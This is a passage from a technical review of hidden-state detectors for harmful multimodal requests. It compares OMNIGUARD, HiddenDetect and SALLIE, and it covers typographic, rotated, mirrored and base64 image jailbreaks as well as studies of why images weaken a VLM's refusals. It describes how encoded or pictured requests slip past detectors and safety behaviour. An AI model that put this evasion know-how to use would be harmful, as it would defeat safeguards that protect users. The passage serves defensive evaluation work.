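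The word list may also cause false alarms. A harmless question about crime could bring "criminal" or "illegal" to the top of the vocabulary scores even if the model would not refuse to answer. Results on XSTest, a typed benchmark of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts for studying exaggerated caution, are consistent with this concern. With LLaVA, HiddenDetect's AUROC was 0.868 on XSTest, compared with 0.976 on the other typed benchmark.

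HiddenDetect also needs a backbone that has learned to refuse. If a VLM's developers did little safety training, its hidden states may never shift much towards refusal words such as "sorry", however accurately they represent the request.

### Finding a layer that pictures and text share

Verma and colleagues' OMNIGUARD, which doesn't depend on refusal words, builds on evidence that language models represent the same content in similar ways across languages and modalities, at least in some layers. A classifier that uses such a layer should be less affected when the form of a request changes.

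To find the layer, they use a measure called the Universality Score, or U-Score. They first define it for English sentences and their translations, then replace the translations with another modality. For pictures and captions, the formula is

U = (1/N) Σ_i cos(p_i, c_i) − (1/(N(N−1))) Σ_{i≠j} cos(p_i, c_j)

Here p_i is the vector for picture i at a given layer, c_i is the vector for its caption, and N is the number of pairs. The first term is the average similarity between a picture and its own caption, and the second is the average similarity between a picture and another picture's caption.

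Suppose there are two photographs, one of a stained jumper and one of a bus, each with a caption. These invented figures show the similarities at two layers:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Jumper photo and jumper caption | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Bus photo and bus caption | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Jumper photo and bus caption | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Bus photo and jumper caption | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Average of matched pairs | 0.94 | 0.68 |
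| Average of unmatched pairs | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| U-Score | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Layer B has a far higher U-Score than layer A because the bus photo there is more similar to its own caption than to the jumper caption. Matched pairs are more similar at layer A, but at that layer the bus photo is as similar to the jumper caption as it is to its own. Almost all the inputs resemble each other at layer A, so high similarity there is weak evidence that a photo and a caption share content.

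A layer like A can arise when all its vectors share a large common part. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0. Adding 3 to every number gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which raises the similarity to 24/25, or 0.96, though the difference between the two vectors hasn't changed. Subtracting the unmatched average is a way to correct for this.

For images, Verma and colleagues used Molmo-7B, an open VLM from the Allen Institute for AI. They took the 517 examples in MM-Vet v2, a general test of VLM abilities, and had Molmo write a caption for each image. They ran the images and captions through Molmo and computed the U-Score at each layer. The score was highest between layers 21 and 25, with a peak at layer 22 of 28.

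A high U-Score is only indirect evidence that a layer suits a harm detector. It shows that a photo of a bus and a sentence about a bus have similar vectors. A typed request and a picture of the same words may still have different vectors, since a caption for that picture could describe just black text on a white background. The measure also doesn't use harm labels, so a layer could score well and still be poor at separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

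The main evidence that the U-Score picks useful layers comes from a text-only model, Llama-3.3-70B, where it peaked at layer 57. Verma and colleagues trained classifiers on four layers and tested them on four sets of toxic and harmless text. Averaged over the four sets, accuracy was 64.1% for layer 10, 73.4% for layer 57, 67.0% for layer 75 and 58.1% for the last layer. These results support avoiding very early and very late layers, but they don't show that layer 57 is better than, say, layer 50. Verma and colleagues report no such accuracy comparison for Molmo, so it isn't clear how much the choice of layer 22 contributed to the image results.

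### From a whole request to one verdict

The classifier needs one vector for each request, however many tokens the request has. OMNIGUARD averages the hidden states of all the tokens, while HiddenDetect and SALLIE use only the hidden state at the last position.

Averaging could make a short typed question hard to detect when the input also contains a large picture. A picture takes up 256 tokens in Gemma-3-4B, so a typed question of fifteen tokens would make up less than 6% of the average. If the picture comes first, the hidden states at its positions usually contain nothing about the question, because each position only takes in information from earlier ones. This matters less for a typographic image, where the request is spread over the picture itself.

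In SALLIE, Azov and colleagues found that using the last position gave a higher F1 than averaging in three of the four combinations of backbone and input type they tested. SALLIE uses a different kind of classifier from OMNIGUARD, so it's unclear whether OMNIGUARD would also improve by switching from averaging to the last position.

OMNIGUARD's classifier is a neural network with two hidden layers, of 512 and 256 units. For a backbone with hidden states as wide as Gemma-3-4B's, it would have about 1.4 million weights, compared with 11 billion in Llama Guard 3 Vision. Training adjusts only this small network and leaves the backbone unchanged.

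This makes the detector very fast. On AdvBench, a set of typed harmful prompts, OMNIGUARD took 0.04 seconds on average, while DuoGuard, the fastest of the guard models, took 4.85 seconds. The comparison leaves out the time the backbone needs to compute its hidden states. That is fair when the backbone will answer the request anyway. But an operator protecting a closed model would have to run an extra VLM, and the detector would then use that VLM's hidden states instead of those of the model answering the request.

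### The training data

For the image classifier, Verma and colleagues used 3,541 pairs of images and questions:

- 2,000 harmful pairs from JailBreakV-28K, a collection of attacks on VLMs
- 1,024 harmful pairs from VLSafe, the harmful typed questions with harmless pictures that Gou and colleagues also used
- 517 benign pairs from MM-Vet v2

That dataset is small compared with those used for LlavaGuard (about 5,500 examples) and Llama Guard 3 Vision (more than 60,000). Also, 85% of its pairs are harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything would usually be right on the training data. This imbalance could encourage OMNIGUARD to flag too much. The text version of OMNIGUARD was trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign examples.

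The 517 benign pairs also determined the choice of layer 22. Reusing them is less of a problem because choosing the layer didn't involve any harm labels. But all the benign training data came from a single benchmark designed to test skills such as recognising objects and reading text, and few real users send such a tidy mix of pictures.

JailBreakV-28K already contains typographic images, some with typography alone and others combining it with generated pictures. In *JailBreakV-28K*, Luo, Ma and colleagues pair 20,000 text-based attacks with images and add 8,000 image-based attacks. The image-based attacks use either FigStep, which presents the request as a picture of text, or a method that uses pictures related to the request.

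A random sample of 2,000 from the whole collection would include about 570 image-based attacks. The actual number may be higher, because Verma and colleagues list the dataset's size as 8,000, which matches the image-based part alone. They don't say how many of their training images were typographic, but very likely some were.

### Results on images

Verma and colleagues compared OMNIGUARD with two guards, Llama Guard 3 Vision and LlavaGuard, and with VLMGuard, a much smaller detector with about 2.2 million parameters. They trained VLMGuard on the same data as OMNIGUARD. The table gives what they call accuracy, in percent.

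| Test set | Llama Guard 3 Vision | VLMGuard | LlavaGuard | OMNIGUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hades | 76.0 | 98.0 | 23.7 | 100 |
| SafeBench | 68.4 | 73.9 | 12.1 | 91.6 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 31.9 | 92.2 | 11.0 | 99.8 |
| RTVLM | 56.5 | 94.0 | 18.5 | 89.0 |
| VLSBench | 4.0 | 74.5 | 42.1 | 92.2 |
| FigStep | 47.4 | 99.8 | 3.4 | 100 |
| **Average, images with questions** | **47.36** | **88.74** | **18.46** | **95.44** |
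| Rotated text | 83.2 | 6.8 | 0 | 100 |
| Mirrored text | 68.0 | 21.0 | 0 | 100 |
| Replaced words | 96.4 | 100 | 0 | 99.6 |
| "Q.R." | 25.4 | 86.2 | 11.4 | 98.8 |
| Base64 text | 98.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Average, typographic sets** | **74.36** | **42.84** | **2.28** | **79.76** |

In Hades and SafeBench, the typed question is harmful by itself. In MM-SafetyBench, RTVLM and VLSBench, it looks harmless until one sees the picture. FigStep and the last five sets put the request in the picture. (The paper doesn't explain the label "Q.R.", and its description of these sets doesn't mention QR codes.)

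OMNIGUARD has the highest average in both groups. Its typographic average would be 99.6% without the base64 pictures, which it almost always misses. It also does well on the three sets where the harm depends on the picture, so averaging over tokens doesn't seem to have completely hidden how the text and picture combine.

The abstract reports a 20.44-point improvement for image prompts, and *MULTIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, gives the same figure. It matches the gap between OMNIGUARD and VLMGuard over all eleven sets, 88.31% against 67.88%. But OMNIGUARD's lead is smaller against the best rival on each kind of input. It leads VLMGuard by 6.7 points on images with questions and Llama Guard 3 Vision by 5.4 points on the typographic sets.

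The comparison with VLMGuard is the most useful one because both detectors were trained on the same data. They perform almost equally on FigStep. When the text in the images is rotated or mirrored, OMNIGUARD flags every image, while VLMGuard flags only 6.8% of the rotated ones and 21% of the mirrored ones. OMNIGUARD's success on these images therefore can't be due to its training data alone. The U-Score, which OMNIGUARD uses to choose a layer, may be part of the reason, but the two detectors also differ in other ways.

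LlavaGuard flagged 3.4% of FigStep, which confirms the earlier guess that it would rarely flag a plain picture of writing. Helff and colleagues built it to judge visual content against a policy, and it scored highest, 42.1%, on VLSBench, where the picture is an essential part of the harm. Its low scores elsewhere mostly show that it is unsuited to screening requests.

### Accuracy here means recall

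A detector could score 100% on each of these sets by flagging everything. Verma and colleagues describe the image sets only in terms of harmful requests and mention no benign test images. LlavaGuard's scores of exactly 0% on four sets also suggest that those sets had no benign images, since a guard that flagged nothing would have scored 50% on a set that was half benign.

In their text results, one classifier that rarely flagged anything scored 0.01% on AdvBench, which is all harmful, and 48.6% on Jigsaw, which mixes toxic and harmless comments. So the "accuracy" in the image table is recall, and the false positive rate is unknown.

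An operator would want to know OMNIGUARD's false positive rate before using it, because its 95.44% could come with a rate of 1% or 40%. In Meta's test of Llama Guard 3 Vision, GPT-4o had good recall but wrongly flagged nearly half of the benign requests. OMNIGUARD's near-zero score on base64 pictures does at least show that it doesn't flag every picture of text.

In the text results, OMNIGUARD has a large lead over PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model, only where false alarms can't lower the score. On translated sets with only harmful prompts, OMNIGUARD led by 19 to 34 points. On Jigsaw and two other sets that seem to contain plenty of harmless text, PolyGuard led by 1 to 3 points. Those three sets contain toxic comments more than harmful requests, which may explain some of the reversal.

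A better image test would include benign requests in the same visual style as the harmful ones, because a detector that reacts only to the style would flag both. *SelfGuard* (2026), which presents another multimodal detector, does this with safe XSTest prompts rendered as FigStep-style images. These have the same changes of font, size and colour, and parts of the text are covered.

### One method, but not one classifier

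Verma and colleagues built three separate detectors for OMNIGUARD, although its name suggests one. The text classifier uses layer 57 of Llama-3.3-70B, the image classifier uses layer 22 of Molmo-7B, and the audio classifier uses layer 21 of LLaMA-Omni 8B. They trained each one on data from its own modality. They didn't train a classifier on text requests and then test it on images, which would have directly tested the idea behind the U-Score.

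The closest test they ran was across languages. They trained the text classifier on 37 of 73 languages, counting ciphers as languages, and tested it on translations into the other 36. It averaged 81.9%, compared with 75.1% for a version of PolyGuard fine-tuned on the same languages. So a classifier on a shared layer can handle some forms of input it wasn't trained on, though five of the seven test sets contain only harmful prompts. Going from English to Welsh is also a smaller change than going from typed text to an image of that text.

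SALLIE comes closer to being a single detector for text and images. Azov and colleagues put typed and visual examples, about 45,000 benign and 20,000 malicious, into one reference set. For a new request, SALLIE finds the most similar examples at each layer and scores the layer by the share that are malicious, so seven out of ten gives 0.7. It then averages the scores over a range of layers.

Even so, SALLIE uses separate settings for text and images, including the layer range, number of neighbours and threshold. Its reference set also contains both text and image attacks, so its results can't show how well a detector built only on text would work on images.

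## Why does the same request look different inside the model when it arrives as an image?

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested text-trained detectors on images in two older VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier to label typed requests as safe or unsafe from the hidden state at the last position. In the middle layers, the classifiers were right about 90% of the time on new typed requests, but only about 60% on requests that included images.

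With images, the classifier labelled about 70% of the unsafe requests as safe (a recall of about 30%), but only about 5% of the safe requests as unsafe. Whether a lower threshold would fix this depends on how the image changes the hidden states.

### An offset and a rotation

A linear detector multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight and adds up the results:

s = w · h + b

Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The score changes only when the hidden state moves along w, so even a large move at right angles to w has no effect on the detector.

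Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the detector uses the first as its score and flags any request that scores above 2. The table shows four invented requests as typed text, then as images under two assumptions.

| Request | Typed | Image adds a constant offset | Image causes a quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign A | (0, −1) | (−3, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Benign B | (1, −2) | (−2, 0) | (2, 1) |
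| Harmful C | (3, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Harmful D | (4, −1) | (1, 1) | (1, 4) |

The detector classifies all four typed requests correctly. When the same requests arrive as images, the offset adds (−3, 2) to each of them, so every score drops by 3 and the detector flags nothing. The AUROC is still 1 because the scores keep their order, and lowering the threshold to −1 makes the detector classify all four correctly again.

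After the quarter turn, the benign requests score 1 and 2 and the harmful ones score 2 and 1. The AUROC is 0.5, and no threshold does better than chance. The second number still separates the two groups, since it is at most 1 for the benign requests and at least 3 for the harmful ones. A new detector trained on labelled images would detect this difference.

Smaller rotations do much less damage. The harmful direction is the line from the average benign hidden state to the average harmful one. If it turns by an angle θ, a detector aligned with the old direction keeps cos θ of the gap between the two averages, which is 87% at 30 degrees, 50% at 60 degrees and nothing at 90. If the averages start three standard deviations apart and the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction, the AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.97 at 30 degrees, 0.86 at 60 and 0.5 at 90.

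Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found this tolerance in real models. Further training had rotated the harmful direction in four families of text-only models by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC of the old detectors on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Those rotations came from changing the model rather than the modality, but the geometry is the same, so a rotation would have to be large to explain a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60%.

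### Why a new threshold would not be enough

Retraining a linear classifier on image inputs can help test whether the change is only an offset or a rotation. Either one would leave benign and harmful requests as far apart as before, so the new classifier should do about as well as the original did on text. When Zou and colleagues trained one, it reached only about 65%.

In their data, the images seem to have had a worse effect than either column of the table shows. This can happen if the image moves harmful requests but not benign ones. Suppose it lowers the first number by 3 for C and D and leaves A and B unchanged. The benign requests are still at (0, −1) and (1, −2), while the harmful ones end up at (0, −2) and (1, −1). These four points are the corners of a square, with the two benign requests at opposite corners. No straight line separates the benign requests from the harmful ones, so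 a linear detector can classify at most three of the four correctly.

The 65% also limits what recalibration could achieve. Moving the text classifier's threshold produces another linear classifier on the same hidden states, which is unlikely to do much better than one trained on images.

However, the comparison changes more than the type of input. Zou and colleagues made the typed version of each request by having a VLM replace the picture with a caption tailored to the user's request. If the picture shows a weapon and the typed question only mentions "this object", the caption may name the weapon outright. Some of the 30-point drop may come from that plainer wording. Both VLMs are also weak by current standards, and if a model can't read a picture, its hidden states will contain little for a detector to find.

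Zou and colleagues also propose a repair called ShiftDC. It compares the hidden state for the image with the one for its caption, and removes the part of the difference that lies along the text-derived safety direction. Safe and unsafe requests then separate again in a plot of LLaVA's hidden states. This result is likely by construction, because the correction gives each input its caption's position along that direction. In effect, ShiftDC takes its safety signal from a description of the picture, as ECSO does, and uses the image for everything else. The improved separation therefore doesn't show that the image's hidden state held a usable safety signal.

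### Recognising harm without refusing it

Zou and colleagues concluded that images make a VLM underestimate how harmful a request is. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) disagree, arguing in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* that the model still recognises the harm but no longer refuses. (They are not the group behind *Jailbroken*.)

The study added pictures to requests whose typed text was openly harmful. The harmful set had 7,290 inputs from two benchmarks, HADES and MM-SafetyBench, and the benign set had 3,000 ordinary image questions. The study split the harmful inputs into those the VLM refused and those it answered. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the main axis of variation in the hidden states separated benign from harmful inputs, and the next axis separated refused from answered ones. Linear classifiers trained on these image inputs told the three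 groups apart almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers.

To measure what the picture does, they first defined a jailbreak direction d, which runs from the average refused input to the average answered one and has length 1. They then took the change in the hidden state when the picture is added to the typed text, and measured how much of it lies along d:

shift = (h_with picture − h_text alone) · d

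Dividing the shift by the total length of the change gives a normalised shift between −1 and 1. If adding a picture moves a hidden state by (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), the shift is 3, the total length is 5 and the normalised shift is 0.6. In the experiments, the normalised shift tended to be above 0.3 for harmful requests that the VLM answered and below 0.1 for benign ones. Refused requests also had smaller shifts than answered ones. The pattern was similar in ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B.

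This is evidence against a constant offset, at least along the jailbreak direction, because a constant offset would have given every input the same shift. Selection may exaggerate the contrast between answered and refused requests, because the requests that the VLM answered with a picture present tend to be those that ended up far along d.

The near-perfect separation of benign from harmful inputs is less convincing. The two groups came from different datasets, and Fomin's results on text show how easily a classifier can learn to recognize the dataset instead of the harm. The typed words were also openly harmful, so the classifier didn't need the picture. Wei and colleagues chose such requests because rewriting the text makes it hard to tell whether the image or the new wording caused a change. Their result and Zou and colleagues' 65% can both be correct, because a VLM may represent harm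 clearly when the user types it and poorly when it depends on the picture.

Many of the harmful answers contained safety warnings, which is another argument that the models recognized the requests as harmful. But the search terms for these warnings included phrases such as "please note that" and "it is important to note", which VLMs also use in answers to harmless questions.

If Wei and colleagues are right, the shift away from refusal would directly lower HiddenDetect's scores. A classifier trained on harm labels could be less affected if its weights are mostly orthogonal to the jailbreak direction. None of these studies compares the two kinds of detector in this way.

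### The refusal axis and the meaning axis

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in newer models. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, they studied requests that look harmless until one sees the picture. They paired each of 300 generated images from MM-SafetyBench with two typed requests, one that named the harmful activity and one that called it only the activity in the image. They then plotted the hidden states on two axes, one for the model's tendency to refuse and one for the meaning of the input.

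In layer 22 of Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 30 of Gemma-3-12B, the two versions of the request were close together on the meaning axis but clearly apart on the refusal axis. The models seem to have represented much the same content either way, but moved closer to refusing only when the typed words were explicit.

The two versions in this plot use the same picture and differ only in their typed wording, so the plot does not compare a typed request with the same words drawn in an image. The meaning axis is also only one direction out of thousands, so two inputs can match on it and still differ on others.

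Xiao and colleagues also examined 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B by hand. In 37%, the model seemed to miss the risky part of the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to that part but didn't treat it as a safety concern. In one such case, it correctly identified a firearm and then gave advice on swapping its parts. The 63% fits Wei and colleagues' account better, while the 37% looks more like a failure to notice the harm, so each explanation probably applies to some requests.

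The hidden-state evidence as a whole fits input-dependent movement, as in the square example, better than it fits an offset or a clean rotation. A new threshold alone would repair the detector after an offset, but it would not here. Rotation is a closer match, but a clean rotation would have let Zou and colleagues' retrained classifier recover, and it didn't. A direct test of rotation would measure the angle between the harmful direction for typed requests and the one for the same requests drawn as pictures, but these studies report other distances and angles.

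### Writing in a picture is closer to typed text

Most of this evidence concerns pictured harm, such as a photograph of a weapon. Typographic images, which are pictures of text, may be a milder change. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten VLMs on 472 harmful requests in several forms. When the harm was in the picture, the typed text was a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown. The averages below cover all ten models.

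| Form of the request | Average refusal rate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Typed, no picture | 92.6% | 79.2–99.6% |
| Written in a picture | 87.5% | 61.7–100% |
| Shown as a harmful picture | 65.3% | 10.4–93.4% |

Moving the words into a picture lowered refusals by about 5 percentage points on average, probably because the models read the writing and then process it much like typed text. Replacing the words with a harmful scene lowered refusals by about 27 points. Some models handle words in pictures much worse than others. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 79.2% of the requests when they were typed and 61.7% when they were written in a picture, while Gemma-4-31B refused slightly more when they were in a picture. Li and colleagues chose requests that models reliably refuse when typed, so other requests might show a different gap.

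Their results also suggest that adding an image may not affect all models in the same way. Zou and colleagues found that even a blank picture pushed hidden states towards the safe side in their older models. In the ten newer models, adding a blank picture to an openly harmful typed request changed the refusal rate by between −7 and +10 points, with Qwen3-VL-2B refusing more often.

Li and colleagues also looked for individual neurons that cause refusals. They found an average of 88 per model for typed requests, but between zero and nine for harmful pictures. Silencing the neurons found for typed requests also lowered refusals of harmful pictures by an average of 20 points, so the two kinds of input share part of the mechanism.

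They conclude that text safety occupies about five directions in the hidden states and visual safety at least 50, which would be a problem for simple detectors. The figures for Qwen2.5-VL don't support this very well. Removing the five best text directions lowered refusals by only 5 points, and removing 100 lowered them by 7, so the effect levelled off while still small. For harmful pictures, removing one direction lowered refusals by 30 points and removing 50 lowered them by 53. But removing one random direction also lowered refusals by 5 points, and removing 50 random directions lowered them by 25. After subtracting these effects, one direction accounts for 25 points and 50 directions for 28. A single direction may therefore contain most of the visual signal they could measure in this model.

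### What refusal rates add

Several studies compare how often a harmful request succeeds in each form. They measure the model's own refusals, not a detector.

*Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared typed requests with requests written in images, using 100 FigStep samples and three VLMs that reason before they answer. The researchers added an instruction telling the model that the input was harmful and to refuse it. The figures are attack success rates.

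| Model | Typed | Written in an image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 0% | 51.5% |
| R1-OneVision | 25.3% | 39.2% |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 2.0% | 21.0% |

The warning instruction accounts for much of the gap in LLaVA-CoT. Without it, the attack success rate was 55.6% for typed requests and 70.1% for images, a difference of 14.5 points, compared with 51.5 points when the warning was included. The warning worked perfectly on typed requests but much less well on images. In the typed condition, LLaVA-CoT also received no picture and ran without its multimodal thinking mode, so the change of mode may explain some of the difference. With only 100 samples, the 14-point gap for R1-OneVision is barely larger than chance could produce.

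*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) reports a similar effect on MM-SafetyBench with models from the Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA families. Moving the whole instruction from typed text into an image raised attack success by 11.6 points on average.

Images may not always make a VLM less safe. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, attacks succeeded 47.18% of the time when the harm was mainly in the text and 32.25% when it was mainly in the image. However, this compares two groups of inputs, so the requests themselves may differ in difficulty.

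### Which links are causal

Wei and colleagues tested for a causal effect by editing LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden states while leaving the inputs unchanged. Removing the shift along the jailbreak direction cut attack success on HADES from 84.9% to 12.4%, while removing an equally large component along a random direction only reduced it to 84.2%. When they instead added a shift along the jailbreak direction for harmful requests that the model had refused, it answered 67.7% to 80.1% of them, depending on the size of the shift. With random directions, it answered at most 1.6%. This is good evidence that movement along the jailbreak direction affects whether this model refuses.

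An intervention by Xiao and colleagues suggests that refusing text requests and refusing image requests still rely partly on the same mechanisms. They took the average hidden state for openly harmful text that the model refused and subtracted the average for risky image requests that it answered. Adding the resulting direction to the hidden states at one early layer cut attack success on FigStep from 28.6% to 12.6% in Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 31.8% to zero in Gemma-3-12B. The later layers evidently still respond to this direction when the request is in a picture. However, directions of this kind also made the models more likely to refuse benign requests, so part of the effect may be a general increase in refusals.

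The role of attention is less certain. Xiao and colleagues found that harmful words received 16.23% of the attention given to text tokens, while harmful parts of pictures received 2.98% of that given to image tokens. Those shares are hard to compare because a picture has many more tokens. If attention were spread evenly, two harmful tokens in a typed request of fifteen would get 13%, and eight in a picture of 256 would get 3%. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) links poorer separation of safe and unsafe inputs with weak attention to the writing in FigStep images. Rewording the typed query to take account of the picture improved the separation, but it also changed the text, so the result doesn't show that attention was the cause.

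The link between this shift and detector failure is still a correlation. The interventions changed the models' answers, but none tested whether undoing the shift would restore the accuracy of a separate detector trained on typed text. Zou and colleagues' 30-point drop shows that such a detector can fail on images, but it combines the effect of changing the form with the effect of moving from a caption to a picture. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to run the detector on the same wording, both typed and rendered as an image, and record its scores as well as its verdicts.

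## What happens when the image must be decoded before it can be understood?

VLMs refuse harmful requests written plainly in a picture almost as often as typed ones, probably because they can read the words. If the text in the picture is encoded, the VLM must also decode it, so it may recognise every character and still fail to recover the request.

Most VLMs can read the wine-stain question straight away when it is drawn in black letters on a white background. Rotating or mirroring the image makes the letters harder to recognise, but they still spell the same words. Base64 replaces the question's 51 characters with 68 others, turning "How" into "SG93". Even a VLM that reads "SG93" perfectly must still work out what it means. A QR code has no letters at all. If the text is unencoded but too faint or blurred for the VLM to make out the characters, there is nothing to decode.

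Whether a picture needs decoding also depends on the VLM. One model may read a short base64 string directly because its training data contained a lot of base64. Another may have to write out the steps or call a decoding tool, and a weaker one may fail.

### Why OMNIGUARD misses base64 pictures

In tests by Verma and colleagues, OMNIGUARD flagged every rotated and mirrored picture of harmful text but only 0.4% of the pictures of base64-encoded text. The collection has 2,510 pictures in five sets, so 0.4% is about two pictures out of 500. VLMGuard and LlavaGuard did no better.

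The most likely reason is that the backbone, Molmo-7B, didn't decode the text, which would leave little sign of harm in its hidden states. Verma and colleagues warn that OMNIGUARD may fail on inputs its backbone doesn't understand. They saw signs of the same problem when they tested Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, on typed ciphers. U-Scores were much lower for 20 ciphers than for natural languages, which suggests that the model often failed to match an encoded sentence with its original. But they don't report whether Molmo can decode base64 text in images, so this explanation is untested.

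The training data may also have contributed. The classifier labeled nearly all the base64 pictures benign, even though most of its training pairs were harmful, which might be expected to make it flag anything unfamiliar. Some of the benign pairs tested text reading, and a picture of meaningless characters may have resembled those more than it resembled an attack.

The text version of OMNIGUARD did much better on typed ciphers, averaging 73.1% accuracy, though this was below its 86.2% average for 53 natural languages. Eight of the 20 ciphers were in its training data, but base64 was not.

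That 73.1% doesn't show that the backbone decoded the ciphers. OMNIGUARD's accuracy was fairly high even for some languages and ciphers where Llama-3.3-70B was close to chance at telling whether a sentence was positive or negative. Most of the test prompts were harmful, so a classifier that tended to flag ciphers as harmful would score well without understanding them.

This effect could be large. The defensive version of AegisGuard, a text guard from NVIDIA, scored 83.2% on ciphers, higher than OMNIGUARD, while the permissive version scored only 44.2%. The two versions probably decode text about equally well, so most of the 39-point gap likely comes from how strictly they treat doubtful inputs.

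### Why Llama Guard 3 Vision flags nearly all of them

Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged 98.8% of the same base64 pictures. It probably didn't decode them, because it flagged only 47.4% of FigStep, where the harmful text is in plain English. A guard that responded to the meaning of the text should do at least as well when the text needs no decoding.

The detector may instead be responding to the pictures' odd appearance. That could explain why it flagged more of the mirrored pictures (68.0%) and rotated ones (83.2%) than of the plain ones. But it also flagged 96.4% of the pictures in which other words replaced the harmful ones, and those presumably look like ordinary writing.

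Typed text could explain both results. According to *Scenes as an Attack Surface* (2026), a study of safety failures in VLMs, the attack that these pictures come from hides the request across the picture and the typed text, and also tries to steer the model. If the guard received that typed text, it may have flagged the attempt to steer the model. Verma and colleagues don't say what text they included with these pictures.

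Without a false positive rate, it's hard to choose between these explanations. One way to measure it would be to encode harmless requests in the same way, with the same typed text. If the guard also flagged 99% of wine-stain questions in base64, it would be detecting the encoding rather than the harm. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* gives another reason for doubt, since small, deliberate changes to the pixels of harmless images made this guard label most of them unsafe.

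An operator might be willing to block disguised requests, since few people need to send a question as an image of base64 text. But the same rule could also block screenshots of error logs or software licence keys, which contain long strings of random-looking characters.

### What the "Q.R." column contains

OMNIGUARD flagged 98.8% of one of the five sets, labelled "MML Q.R.". The "Q.R." almost certainly means "query-related" or "query-relevant", not QR codes.

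*Scenes as an Attack Surface* lists four encodings in the MML collection: word replacement, mirroring, rotation and base64. It treats "QR-Related" as a separate set, which pairs each harmful question with a related picture, and traces the set to MM-SafetyBench. "QR" seems to stand for "query-relevant", a phrase in the abstract of *MM-SafetyBench*, rather than for QR codes. *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage* (2024), which introduced the MML pictures, compares them with a set called "QueryRelated", whose files are about 1.5 MB each, far larger than a black-and-white QR code needs to be.

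The detectors' scores are consistent with this. All four scored within seven points of their MM-SafetyBench results on the "Q.R." set. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 25.4% on "Q.R." and 31.9% on MM-SafetyBench, and VLMGuard scored 86.2% and 92.2%. LlavaGuard flagged 11.4% of "Q.R." and 11.0% of MM-SafetyBench, but none of the pictures in the other four sets.

OMNIGUARD has the higher average on the typographic sets only when the "Q.R." set is included. Without it, Llama Guard 3 Vision leads by 86.6% to 75.0%. That lead comes entirely from the base64 pictures, where Llama Guard 3 Vision's flags may have little to do with the request, so it isn't good evidence that Llama Guard 3 Vision is the better detector. OMNIGUARD is still well ahead on the rotated, mirrored and replaced-word pictures.

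### Real QR codes

Apparently no one has published tests of VLM harm detectors on requests in real QR codes. The closest work is about phishing. *QRNet* (2026) presents a neural network that classifies QR codes as benign or malicious from the image alone, before anyone opens the link. The study used more than a million QR code images and compared the network with 12 other models.

Good results at detecting phishing links in QR codes might not carry over to harmful requests. A QR code stores data as a grid of black and white squares, and longer data need a denser grid. If phishing links tend to be longer than ordinary ones, a classifier could detect them from the grid's density without decoding anything. There is no obvious reason for harmful questions to be longer than harmless ones.

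Ordinary software can decode a QR code exactly, so an operator could decode it first and screen the text with a detector for typed requests. But if the text is a web address, it may reveal little about the page it links to.

Base64 in a picture is less convenient to decode because the characters must first be transcribed. One wrong character can corrupt one or two letters of the decoded text, and a missing character can scramble everything after it. A transcript accurate enough for a plain sentence may therefore be useless for base64.

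### Lettering that people can read and models can't

Three studies tested VLMs on pictures containing words that people can usually see but models often miss. None tested a separate detector, but they show what information might be available to one.

In *Resolution Thresholds in VLM Detection of Harmful ASCII Art*, Hua and West (2026) studied offensive words written in large letters made of many small characters. They drew 20 English and 20 Chinese words, each with eight kinds of small character at ten image sizes, for a total of 3,200 pictures. They then asked eight VLMs to label the emotion in each picture and counted "negative" as a detection.

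The models detected 45.3% of the words when the letters were made of solid blocks, but only 6.2% when the letters were made of small, positive English words. Hua and West think the models read the small words and miss the large shape. Shrinking the pictures often helped, presumably because the small words blurred together. Detection fell significantly as the pictures got larger in 37 of the 62 combinations of model and character type that could be tested for a trend, and rose significantly in none.

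The emotion label is a rough measure of whether a model has read the word. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash read a thinly disguised swear word but called the picture neutral, which counted as a miss. The study also included no harmless words, so it can't show how often the models would call those negative.

*When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the one that looked for safety neurons, measured reading more directly. Its benchmark, CamHarmTI, has more than 4,500 social media posts in which a word hidden in a picture completes a harmful message. In some pictures, objects such as seashells spell the word. In others, parts of the scene, such as people and their belongings, form it less obviously. In a third kind, slight changes in brightness form the letters.

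The table shows the percentage of hidden words read correctly. Four people who knew there were hidden words examined 300 posts each. The last column is for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on 500 examples of each type.

| How the picture shows the word | People | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain black text | – | 100 | 100 | – |
| Objects spelling the word | 97.0 | 90.6 | 70.4 | 97.8 |
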